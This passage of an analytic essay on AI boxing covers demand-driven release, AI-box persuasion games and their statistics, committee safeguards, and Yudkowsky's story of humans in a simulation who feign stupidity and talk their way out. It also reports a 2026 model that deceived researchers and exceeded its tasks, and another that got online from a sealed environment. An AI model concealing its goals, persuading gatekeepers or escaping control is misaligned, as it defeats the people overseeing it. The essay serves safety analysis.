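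Pleading alone may not achieve much, since liberal democracies keep some human prisoners locked up for life however much they plead. But an AI could offer something those prisoners rarely can, such as a cure for schizophrenia. Feynman's version is stronger because the public acts out of self-interest rather than pity, and because an AI that never asks for anything arouses less suspicion. Fabulich's remark about the space heater had also touched on self-interest.

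J. Andrew Rogers (2004) added competitors to the argument. He was very likely the James Rogers whose hopes for a controlled deployment Fabulich had been answering in 2000. On SL4 in April 2004, Elias Sinderson asked him whether it was reasonable to assume that anyone could control a successful AI project. Rogers thought there was "a pretty strong argument from theory" that nobody could control a sufficiently intelligent AI, but he argued on other grounds that the owners would lose control.

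Rogers began by observing that AI, like money, has no value unless somebody uses it. A stronger AI has more uses and is worth more. But the stronger it is and the more its owner uses it, the more likely the owner is to meet a rival who also has one. Rogers thought AI would be cheap to implement, as advanced technologies go, and relatively easy to steal, so a rival with more money could overtake the owner by building something bigger. The owner can keep the AI secret and tightly controlled, but bolder groups will eventually pull ahead. Or the owner can strengthen it as fast as possible to stay ahead, but it soon becomes too strong for anyone to control. Rogers expected the average outcome to be almost the same either way.

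He used "control" in two senses here. The cautious owner keeps control of their own AI but loses control of what happens elsewhere. Caution can delay the dangerous AI only by the length of the owner's lead. If the nearest rival is two years behind and will not slow down, the delay is two years at most, which may still be worth having if someone uses the time to make the AI safer. Yudkowsky had warned in 1998 that less careful groups would get ahead, but his reason was the cost of good security. Rogers's race would happen even if security cost nothing, because the cautious owner falls behind by not using the AI enough.

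Rogers's argument is weakest where he assumes that entering the field is cheap. Hundreds of possible builders would have no hope of agreeing to go slowly, but if only a handful could afford to compete, they might agree, or a government might force them to slow down. Rogers added that he was not making a technical case, and that he thought AI was more controllable in theory than some others on the list did.

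### How capable the AI must be

Feynman called his AI an SI, and one mind that produced all five gifts would probably be one. But any one of the gifts would create some pressure to release the AI, and humans have already produced several of them. Investors have made themselves billionaires, counsellors have saved marriages, and religious founders have drawn far larger followings than Feynman's guru. Even an AI somewhat worse than a good human professional could create that pressure if it cost much less and was available at any hour.

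Feynman's condition was that the AI be "smart enough that people on the outside really want to talk to it". Whether they do depends on what else they could get for their money, and hardly at all on how the AI compares with its jailers. The argument from demand therefore doesn't depend on the AI being much smarter than its jailers. It doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either, since a slow one would, if anything, give the AI more time to become popular.

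Ability matters more for concealment. Suppose the owner starts with even odds that the AI is Friendly, and that an unfriendly one would give itself away in one visit out of three. Five pleasant visits then raise the chance that the AI is Friendly to about 88 per cent. If an unfriendly AI would never give itself away, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many visits there are. To conceal itself this well, the AI has to understand that good behaviour leads to release, which Brown had expected even of a mild transhuman, but it does not have to be a Power.

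Just as many customers would want the AI released if it weren't scheming and had no interest in its own freedom. Its owners would find out what its goals were only once it could act on them more freely.

The harm after release also depends on the AI's ability, though less than it would after a break-out. An AI that escaped through a software flaw would have to find its own money and allies, probably while people hunted for it. Feynman's AI already has both, because its admirers provided them.

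### A rule against release

Forbidding release altogether is the obvious reply, but if the AI is Friendly, a permanent ban gives up most of the good it could do, and the people outside who want that good will keep asking for it. Under such a ban, the gatekeepers would have no decision to make, and the AI would gain nothing by behaving well. Feynman had already granted that this kind of jail is easy to run, but it is no longer a quarantine.

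The rule would also have to define release. Suppose a broker types market prices into the terminal every morning and places whatever trades the AI recommends. The AI is then running a mutual fund without leaving its box. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict what people do with the AI's answers as well as who can release it, and that would rule out much of what makes the AI worth keeping.

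Giving several people a veto helps less than it seems to. If release needs three keys, and the AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of persuading each holder, it gets all three 0.8 per cent of the time. But the key holders in Feynman's story would be responding to the same news about the same pill, so their decisions would be correlated, and the AI's chance of getting all three keys could be much closer to 20 per cent.

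Drug licensing is a more hopeful precedent. Regulators keep medicines that desperate patients want off the market, often for years, until trials are complete. The law binds every manufacturer, so no company falls behind its competitors by waiting. A similar legal ban on releasing AIs would partly answer Rogers. However, an AI, unlike a drug, could know it was being tested and behave well until it was released. A ban could hold for as long as the public supported it and nobody stole a copy of the AI, but the owners would still not know when it was safe to relax the ban.

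### Release and restraint in 2026

Commercial AI never went through Feynman's stages. Companies offered chatbots to the public over the internet from early on, rather than isolating them until crowds gathered outside. To that extent, demand was stronger than in the story, because it shaped the products before there was any confinement to end. The companies also thought these systems were safe enough to sell, so their early release is little evidence of what would happen with an AI that its own makers distrust.

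OpenAI provided a better test in the autumn of 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. According to the report, the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, but in internal testing it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done.

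OpenAI therefore gave up a launch because of its own test results, despite fierce commercial competition. This is hard to reconcile with any version of the demand claim in which the customers always win. It is less of a problem for Feynman, because the AI in his scenario behaves impeccably and its owner, unlike OpenAI, has no evidence of bad behaviour to show the directors.

OpenAI's restraint ended on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancelled model was due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra.

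InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, states that the model was immediately available to paying subscribers and to programmers who wanted to build it into their own products. OpenAI rated the model's risks as "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public system with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests.

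One could read this as Feynman's story with a short interruption, since a model that OpenAI rated as dangerous reached the public within weeks of a cancellation on safety grounds. OpenAI could reply that it used the interval to put stronger safeguards in place, and that the ratings measure what a model can do, not whether it stays within its instructions. That reply is reasonable, but an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the decision was due to the safeguards and how much to the customers.

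OpenAI was under pressure from its main competitor, Anthropic. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, though this does not prove that the rivalry set the date. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on the Agents' Last Exam test, at a twentieth of the cost. This looks like Rogers's race, except that competing takes enormous sums of money. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and few groups can compete on that scale. Both companies had said it would make sense to pace development, the kind of agreement that the low barriers to entry in Rogers's race would have ruled out. So far, both had continued to launch new models.

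Feynman described demand from people outside the laboratory, but the people responsible for containing a system can also be its users. InfoCity reports that OpenAI's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside Astra, as their standard model. People who rely on a system every day have a personal reason to keep it running, and some of them may also help decide whether it is safe.

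Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone back to something like a box for its unfinished models. It stopped training its most capable systems in September after one of them got online from a supposedly sealed environment. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company now intends to train such models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI is thus isolating models that outsiders cannot yet buy, while the models it sells are connected. We would expect this pattern if the demand claim were true, but it could also arise because finished models have been through safety training and tests that unfinished ones have not.

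Public pressure can also push toward keeping an AI confined, though nobody in Feynman's story campaigns for that. Business Standard describes how the incidents of 2026 and stark warnings from inside the industry brought the safety debate into the mainstream.

The systems on sale in 2026 were also less free than Feynman's AI at the end of his story. OpenAI sells access to Astra but runs the model itself, so it can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and, in principle, switch it off. Switching off a popular model can be difficult, however. In a LessWrong discussion under *abramdemski's shortform*, one writer claimed that a model had "resisted shutdown" because its "brainwashed minions" had got it back online after its makers withdrew it. Another contributor asked people to be clearer about whether they meant that the model had strategically acted, across many conversations, to keep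 itself running. If enough users say they miss a model, the company has a reason to bring it back, whether or not the model acted strategically to stay running.

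## The AI-box games of 2002 and what they were meant to prove

Feynman left mind control out of his story because some readers doubted it. Yudkowsky had met the same doubts so often that he wrote them up as a dialogue, which he posted to the SL4 list on 6 July 2002 (Yudkowsky, 2002, *AI-Box Experiments*). One speaker makes the usual proposal to keep the AI in a sealed box. The other answers that a transhuman AI would talk its programmers into releasing it, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker says a person can always refuse, and can't imagine anything even a transhuman could say to change that.

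The second speaker can't produce the words that would persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI, because he thinks only a transhuman mind would find them. The first speaker takes their absence as a sign that they don't exist. Argument alone can't settle this, so the second speaker offers a bet. He will play the AI in a private text chat, the first speaker will play the gatekeeper, and they will talk for at least two hours. The first speaker can resolve beforehand to believe anything, as strongly as he likes. If he hasn't released the AI by the end, he gets $10.

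In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) later objected that when doubters can't think of an argument that would convince them, they have only run a mental search that hasn't found one yet. That is true, but a failed search is still some evidence. Someone who tries hard to think of a reason to sell their house at half price, and can't, has learned something about how likely they are to sell. The bet tested how far such evidence could be trusted.

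### The rules

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10, and against David McFadzean in July for $20. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol only after the second game. He says that he had voluntarily followed its restrictions on the AI player in both games, and that he wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

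Under the protocol, the AI can promise or threaten anything inside the fiction, but the person playing it can't offer the gatekeeper real money or send anyone to threaten him. The AI player can lie freely, but he wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting him to accept the blueprint of a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore tests only persuasion, not the side-channel or output claims.

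The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up. He can resist with logic or without it, step out of character, or refuse to be convinced. But he can't threaten to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom, at least during the minimum time. Yudkowsky had counted on that defence when he imagined himself as the guard in 1999. The gatekeeper also can't stall by asking for a real cure for cancer, because the AI player can say he has been given one, and the game treats it as genuine. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

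The game also has only one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might escape lax security by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but he was not trying to simulate that.

Under the rules, the AI player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI. If the gatekeeper says he is reading its source code, the AI player tells him what he finds there, because the AI is assumed to be advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. This rule matters because it builds part of the gap claim into the game. An AI slightly above human level might be unable to hide its reasoning from people with full access to its hardware, and a test that it couldn't fake would be the gatekeeper's best protection.

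The gatekeeper can ignore such results and say that he doesn't care how the AI was built and won't let it out. That strategy wins the game, but it is awkward for somebody who wanted the box as a quarantine. A real gatekeeper would have to be open to good evidence, which makes him easier to fool than a player who has decided to say no for two hours.

### Three wins in five

Russell and McFadzean both released the AI. McFadzean already knew that Russell had done so and had told Yudkowsky that this was not proof. Yudkowsky told the list that McFadzean's game lasted about four hours, which was possible because two hours was only the minimum time a gatekeeper had to listen.

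People then offered Yudkowsky much larger sums, such as $5,000 if he could talk them into releasing him. They seemed to him more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. After checking that his opponents could afford to lose, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose". His page of rules still lists only the two earlier games, both of which he won.

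The results refute the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to refuse can be persuaded to release the AI, since a single genuine release is a counterexample. The games also show that "I can't imagine what would persuade me" is a poor guide to whether someone can be persuaded, because McFadzean said very nearly that before he lost. Yudkowsky won these two games with only human intelligence, although he had guessed in 1999 that a determined guard might have a fair fight with an AI four times as intelligent as the guard. The wins therefore came more easily than his earlier view would have predicted.

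The games give very little evidence of how often such persuasion works. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won three of the five, so the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for his chance of winning runs from about 15 per cent to about 95 per cent. A player with the lower chance would win three or more games out of five only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with the higher chance would win three or fewer equally rarely. The results are therefore consistent with Yudkowsky being a player who usually lost or one who nearly always won.

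A very low estimate of his chance of winning looks wrong, at least for this player and these opponents. If his chance in each game had been 1 per cent, he would have won three or more games in only about one of every 100,000 sets of five.

Even the wide interval assumes that the gatekeepers were a random sample of some larger group, which they were not. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, though he relaxed the second condition for the high-stakes games. All five were interested enough to spend an evening on the question with him, and people who enjoy following a strange argument to its end may be easier to persuade than a security guard with no interest in the subject. Yudkowsky was not a typical AI player either.

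The results suggest that money made a difference, since he won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes games. But if his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, there would still have been a 30% chance of his winning both low-stakes games. The gatekeepers in the high-stakes games also held different views and knew he had won before, so money was not the only difference.

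If money did matter, it is unclear which games were more realistic. A gatekeeper who stands to lose thousands of dollars has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the imaginary AI, and he can keep refusing even when he thinks his character ought to give in. A real gatekeeper who believed the one-failure claim would have a far stronger reason to refuse than any bet could give him. He would also have real reasons to give in, if he thought the AI was probably Friendly and could cure diseases. In the low-stakes games, the reasons on both sides are imaginary, and a large bet adds a real reason only to refuse.

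### The objections of July 2002

The thread that followed Yudkowsky's announcement went over many of these points within three days. Michael Wiik thought the idea ridiculous. He wasn't sure what the experiments would prove, and he asked what would happen if the AI player lied, starting with his promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on whether anyone has broken the rules, and that the AI wins only if the gatekeeper himself tells the list that he released it. The AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky added, "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself."

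This deals with a dishonest AI player but not with a gatekeeper who has his own reasons for letting the AI out. He might decide that a reported release would make people more careful about AI, and that this was worth more than $10. The ban on real-world inducements clearly covers bribes and threats, but it is less clear whether it covers an appeal to the good of the cause. Outsiders have only the players' accounts to go on. Yudkowsky has said that he did not bribe anyone or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment, and that he used no clever trick but "just did it the hard way".

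Yudkowsky gave Wiik a limited account of what the games proved. He wanted to refute people who kept saying that they would hold an AI until it convinced them it was Friendly, and that they couldn't imagine what even a transhuman AI could say to move them against their will. The two games do this fairly well, if the reports are honest. In the same reply he made the much stronger claim that an AI could "hack into the surrounding humans mentally", which two wins against volunteers can't establish.

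Colin Hales objected to the scenario itself, and Yudkowsky mostly agreed with him. Hales wrote that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place.

In a longer message, Hales called the scenario circular and good only as a game, because an AI that knows people well enough to persuade them to release it "is out already". He also thought that raising an AI in a sensory lock-up would teach it the lessons of deprivation, which he called a recipe for "an AI worth fearing". He wanted it out of the box from its first day, learning to be nice from people who were nice to it, though he admitted that this would either work or kill everyone.

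His first point treats two kinds of contact as one. Information can enter a box without influence leaving it. Builders could copy a library of novels, histories and psychology textbooks onto the machine and then seal it, and the AI could learn a great deal about human motives without affecting anyone. Hales doubted that this would be enough, and compared it to learning about sex from a dictionary. Yudkowsky had a lifetime of human company before he played the games, so they show what someone who already understands people can do with text. They can't settle whether reading would give a sealed AI that understanding.

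Hales's second point is about how to raise an AI, and it could be right even if no AI ever escaped its box. It doesn't help anyone who already has an AI they don't trust.

Hal Finney, who had contributed to Hanson's 1998 discussion of the Singularity, was the most impressed of the critics. He would never have believed that people with an apparently firm commitment could change their minds in two hours. But he wondered how committed they had been, what they had imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that each gatekeeper first hold a public conversation in which other people could ask these questions and suggest reasons for refusing. Anyone could then read the transcript to see how determined the gatekeeper had been before he changed his mind.

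Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time. It would have made a release more impressive. It would also have given the gatekeeper another reason to refuse, because he would have staked his reputation by explaining to a whole mailing list why he would never give in. That might make the game more realistic, since real gatekeepers would have employers and colleagues to answer to.

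Anders Sandberg suggested running the game as a role-playing session, with a committee of gatekeepers together in one room and a setting that gave the players stronger reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky was interested but asked anyone who tried it to report it as role-playing. He wrote that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas it would have been an acceptable result of the experiment if the AI had no chance at all.

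A list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused, saying that people who read the transcript would claim it wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he argued, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer.

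The first reason is fair. A skilled persuader chooses arguments to suit the listener, so a reader unmoved by what worked on Russell might have lost to something else. But secrecy also prevents readers from finding out whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real AI, and it prevents builders from learning from the result. In *The AI Box Experiment*, on a forum for players of a science-fiction game, Byzantine Laser wanted a list of the winning tactics as a starting point for defending against them. Another contributor, Arenamontanus, thought such a list would help only a little, because blocking every trick humans had thought of would be like chimpanzees building a trap for people that no chimpanzee could escape.

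Yudkowsky, who never claimed the games were scientific, calls their results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page of rules. He leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

### Later players

Others took up the game, including Justin Corwin, whose 26 trials are listed on the AI Alignment Forum's reference page on boxing. He also talked his way out in many of them, but not all. He set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. Corwin's trials therefore avoid one source of bias, which is that gatekeepers may volunteer because the game appeals to them.

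The LessWrong user Tuxedage described his games more fully than any other player. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he reported winning as the AI against a user called SoundLogic. A third party read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which is a good compromise between secrecy and publication. Despite his win, Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and regarded their defeats as anomalies.

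When someone later asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by the release, he thought about it a fair bit and said he didn't. He described it as more like a phase the AI player had induced in him than a momentary lapse. If this kind of persuasion wears off, a simple defence would be a compulsory delay between the decision and the release, which would give the gatekeeper time to recover. Yudkowsky's rules remove that defence, because the AI player can declare in one line that a week has passed.

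In September 2013 Tuxedage reported losing two games, each played for $300, or $750 if he won. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had put his own chance of losing at 2 per cent. He negotiated a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the imaginary world, and afterwards he was convinced he would have lost without it. The other gatekeeper, who had given Tuxedage less than a 1 per cent chance of winning, held out for five hours and then said he had nearly given in. After a further game, Tuxedage's record stood at three wins and three losses.

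In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described a more recent game with no money at stake. Datawitch released the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours. Several readers were unimpressed. One had won easily in 2015, and another, who had won as gatekeeper and never reported it, wondered about publication bias. Such bias could greatly inflate the AI's apparent success rate. If AI players won one game in ten, and people wrote up every AI win but only a fifth of the AI losses, the AI would win 36 per cent of the published games.

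Another reader offered to play gatekeeper and to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him give in. At those odds an AI player would break even with a 9 per cent chance of success. The reader predicted that nobody would accept. Datawitch replied to the sceptics that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than real life, because he has to hold out for only two hours rather than every working day against a superintelligence.

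### More than one gatekeeper

In all these games, one person alone could release the AI. On his page, Yudkowsky suggests variants in which the AI must convince some or all members of a committee, but he left them for others to try. The arrangement greatly affects the AI's chance of release. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading each person.

If an AI has a 5 per cent chance of persuading any one person to release it, and any one of 20 people can do so, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so it gets out about 64 per cent of the time. If three people must all agree, its chance is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A laboratory where any technician can open the door is therefore far less safe than one with a single gatekeeper, and a laboratory that requires several signatures is far safer.

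Independence may fail for several reasons. The staff have probably had the same training and read the same books, so an argument that works on one may work on the rest. The AI can learn from its failures with the first person before it speaks to the second. Someone it has already convinced can also argue its case to colleagues over lunch, and they may trust that person much more than they trust the AI. In the extreme case, the AI either has an argument that works on everybody, with a probability of 5 per cent, or has none that works on anybody. The number of gatekeepers then makes no difference:

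| Who must agree to the release | Chance of release if people are independent | Chance if one argument works on everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|
| The only gatekeeper | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of 20 | 64% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 5% |
| All three | 0.01% | 5% |

Shared weaknesses make the laboratory where anyone can open the door safer, but they remove most of the advantage of requiring three signatures. Real cases would fall somewhere between the two columns, and nobody knows where.

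The signatures also become a weaker safeguard over time. If each of the three people has a 5 per cent chance of giving in each year, and stays convinced afterwards, then after 20 years each has a 64 per cent chance of having given in. The chance that all three have given in is about 26 per cent, even if they never influence one another. Replacing the staff regularly would help. It would also help if people typically change their minds back, as SoundLogic did, because they could then withdraw their signatures.

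Prisons offer some evidence that organisations can be harder to persuade than individuals. Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few talk their way out. A prison can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner is less likely to try because he must also get the prisoner past a guard at the front door who hardly knows the prisoner. The equivalent for an AI would be to give control of the computers and their outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it.

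*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* applies the same comparison to Yudkowsky and doubts that someone who can talk his way out in about half of these games could get a real prison guard to release him in a few hours. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the games as a measure of how easily guards give in. But it doesn't show that guards could resist a much better persuader, since prisons hold only humans.

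One of Yudkowsky's own suggestions is a committee whose members have the right to release the AI only by acting together, although each is physically able to release it alone. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely. If the AI fails to persuade one member, a truthful report makes the others harder to persuade. But a member it has won over can lie about what it said.

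## "That Alien Message", 2008: the jailers as the slow, dull party

The AI-box games could only set one human against another. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published on Overcoming Bias on 22 May 2008, put humanity in the box to suggest what it would be like to guard a far more capable mind. Several readers admitted in the comments that they realised only late in the story that the humans stood for the AI and the aliens for its makers.

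### Humanity in the box

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand, instead of one in a million, could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, one star each second. Only observers near Earth see the changes at regular intervals. People treat the changes as a message in bits, which stops after 4,194,304 changes (32 × 512 × 256), about a month and a half later.

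The whole message is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. Its bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are similar: only 7 bits differ between the first and second. After 16,384 bits the message roughly repeats itself, which suggests a picture with rows of 512 groups. After years of work, researchers have two main theories: that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. To catch theories that fit only the data they came from, researchers show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

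Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to disprove the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

After thousands of years of further grids, people realise that they are watching creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that the aliens are not very bright, and that their own universe is a simulation on an alien computer. They decide not to look for bugs in it, a possible side channel, in case they shut themselves down. Instead they study the aliens' psychology, plan how to talk their way out, and pretend to be stupid.

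A million years later, the aliens show them how to reply. The humans take thirty minutes of alien time to learn how their captors think and persuade them to grant internet access, and another five to work out the network's protocols. They break into servers, read the aliens' physics papers and solve the local equivalent of protein folding, the problem of how a protein's chemical sequence determines its shape. Then they send disguised orders to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones. By then, three alien days have passed since first contact.

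The humans persuade the aliens to connect them, then act on the aliens' world through an inhabitant who follows their instructions. The plot therefore illustrates both the persuasion claim and the output claim. But Yudkowsky doesn't say what the humans told the aliens to win them over, just as Vinge didn't say what advice his prisoner gave. Yudkowsky makes the humans' success plausible by assuming that a mind can infer a great deal from little data, that it has vastly more time to think than its captors, and that its captors can't tell how capable it is. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others were true.

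Self-improvement plays no part in the escape. Whenever the humans try to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts. Yudkowsky says he needed this device to keep human characters in the story for so long. The gap between prisoners and jailers is there from the start, when the stars first flicker. The story is therefore about what a huge gap would allow, and gives no reason to think one would open quickly.

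### What a bit can tell

Yudkowsky was answering people who told him there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed. One extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. A 1, which occurs with probability p, eliminates the hypotheses predicting a 0, whose share is 1 − p. A 0, which occurs with probability 1 − p, eliminates the share p. The expected share eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at one half, when p is one half. When p is 0.99, the expected share is only about 2 per cent, because the bit is nearly always the one the observer expected. A surprising bit can eliminate far more than half, but such bits are rare by definition.

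Each ideal bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so thirty can pick out one from a billion equally likely ones. The story's first grid could in principle pick out one from 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Yudkowsky thought people heard "bounded" and imagined a bound of ordinary size. He wrote that the power of a supernova is bounded too, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it.

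Yudkowsky considered his fictional scientists far less capable than Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and discards those that conflict with the data. But no real AI could follow the method either, since it requires infinite computing power. So jailers can't rely on information theory to protect them, nor can they use it to predict how well a machine that could actually be built would do.

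Counting bits also exaggerates how much information a message contains. Yudkowsky himself noted that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He describes the first grid as highly redundant, so it contains far less than four million bits of information.

In a comment, one reader calculated the advantage of a better reasoner over a weaker one when each receives one bit of data a day. The totals were wrong, but the method is sound. Someone who eliminates half of the remaining possibilities each day narrows a billion hypotheses to one in 30 days, while someone who eliminates a quarter takes 72 days. The weaker reasoner needs 2.4 times as much data, which is a serious handicap in a race but a minor one for a prisoner whose jailers keep supplying data.

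### The falling apple

The boldest claim in the story's commentary is that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though Yudkowsky allowed that it might not be the leading hypothesis. In LessWrong's milder later summary, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a huge team of physicists and cryptographers deduces something like Galileo's law, that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate, from one or two frames. Taken literally, even this would require more frames. Two show how far the apple has moved, but measuring its acceleration takes at least three, and checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth.

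titotal, a computational physicist, took on the stronger claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay allows the AI to decode the images and do any mathematics it likes. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could work out that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame could reveal acceleration. But the returns soon diminish. After twenty frames of steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

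Newton's law, under which all masses attract one another, is already a problem. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If only the gravity between the apples acted on them, each would move a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's distance is about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that a body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lay out of view. It could more simply suppose that everything accelerates downwards, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

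General relativity is further out of reach. One classic piece of evidence for it is a drift in Mercury's orbit that differs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. As titotal points out, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg weight, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind just to measure the attraction between two balls. The AI's two pictures could also be misleading. titotal asked readers to study pictures of an apple and a field of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

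titotal was attacking a somewhat stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that the theory would be "under direct consideration", which titotal read as giving it a decent probability. An AI that had explored the mathematics of curved space might well list general relativity among the theories compatible with three frames, along with an enormous number of others. It could then keep the list until better data arrived. But a prisoner has to choose what to do, and a theory with a minute probability is little help with that. On the question of what the AI could use, titotal has the better argument.

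### Learning about the jailers

An imprisoned AI also needs to understand its jailers more than it needs to understand gravity. In the 2008 comments, one reader doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since many different alien species could have filmed it. A reader called Marcello replied with a list, thought up in five minutes, of things the video might reveal, such as the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the structure of the camera, and the fact that its makers see in colour.

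The first reader replied that these facts would narrow the possibilities but leave the AI far from knowing how to manipulate anyone, because very different minds could evolve on a planet with the same air and gravity. That seems right, and it fits the story, in which the humans get their physics from a few grids but watch the aliens for about a million years and then talk to them before attempting an escape. A later reader thought this undermined the moral, since the humans infer brilliantly from three frames but learn little more than "rock" from the next hundred thousand.

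Another objection in 2008 was that the humans could decode the message only because they could compare it with their own world. They already knew mathematics, physics and evolutionary psychology when the first star flickered, whereas an AI that had seen only a few frames would know none of this.

This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's falling-apple example, but it does little to show that a box would hold a superintelligence. titotal conceded that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the essay, and an AI as ignorant of people as the one Moss imagined would be of little use to its owners. The argument against boxing therefore doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claims about what an AI could learn from tiny amounts of data.

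### Half a billion years in three days

By the end of the story, half a billion years have passed for the humans and three days for the aliens. The ratio is 5 × 10⁸ × 365.25 / 3, or about 6 × 10¹⁰, so each second for the aliens is about 1,900 years for the humans. Vinge's prisoner had a speed advantage of a million, sixty thousand times smaller. The aliens also don't know how slowly they are talking. For them, the ten years between grids last about five thousandths of a second, and the grids are frames from a low-resolution camera running at nearly 200 frames a second.

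A reader called bambi mocked the story as a warning against building something as clever as billions of very smart people, running it "a hundred trillion times faster" than us and then paying no attention to it. "So, um, let's not then," bambi concluded. Bambi overstated the speed more than a thousandfold, but the complaint is fair. Another reader answered that avoiding this disaster doesn't make every less extreme AI safe. Years later, someone else called the time gap "completely unrealistic" but granted that the story helps people who assume a machine must think at human speed.

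The escape doesn't need anything like so large a ratio. The humans spend about seventy years on the first seven grids and a century on protein folding, or 170 years of research. Nearly all of the three alien days must be waiting, since talking to the aliens and learning their protocols accounts for only 35 minutes. Suppose, then, that an escape requires 170 years of research and three days of waiting for things to happen outside. If the prisoners think R times faster than their captors, it takes

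3 days + (170 years / R).

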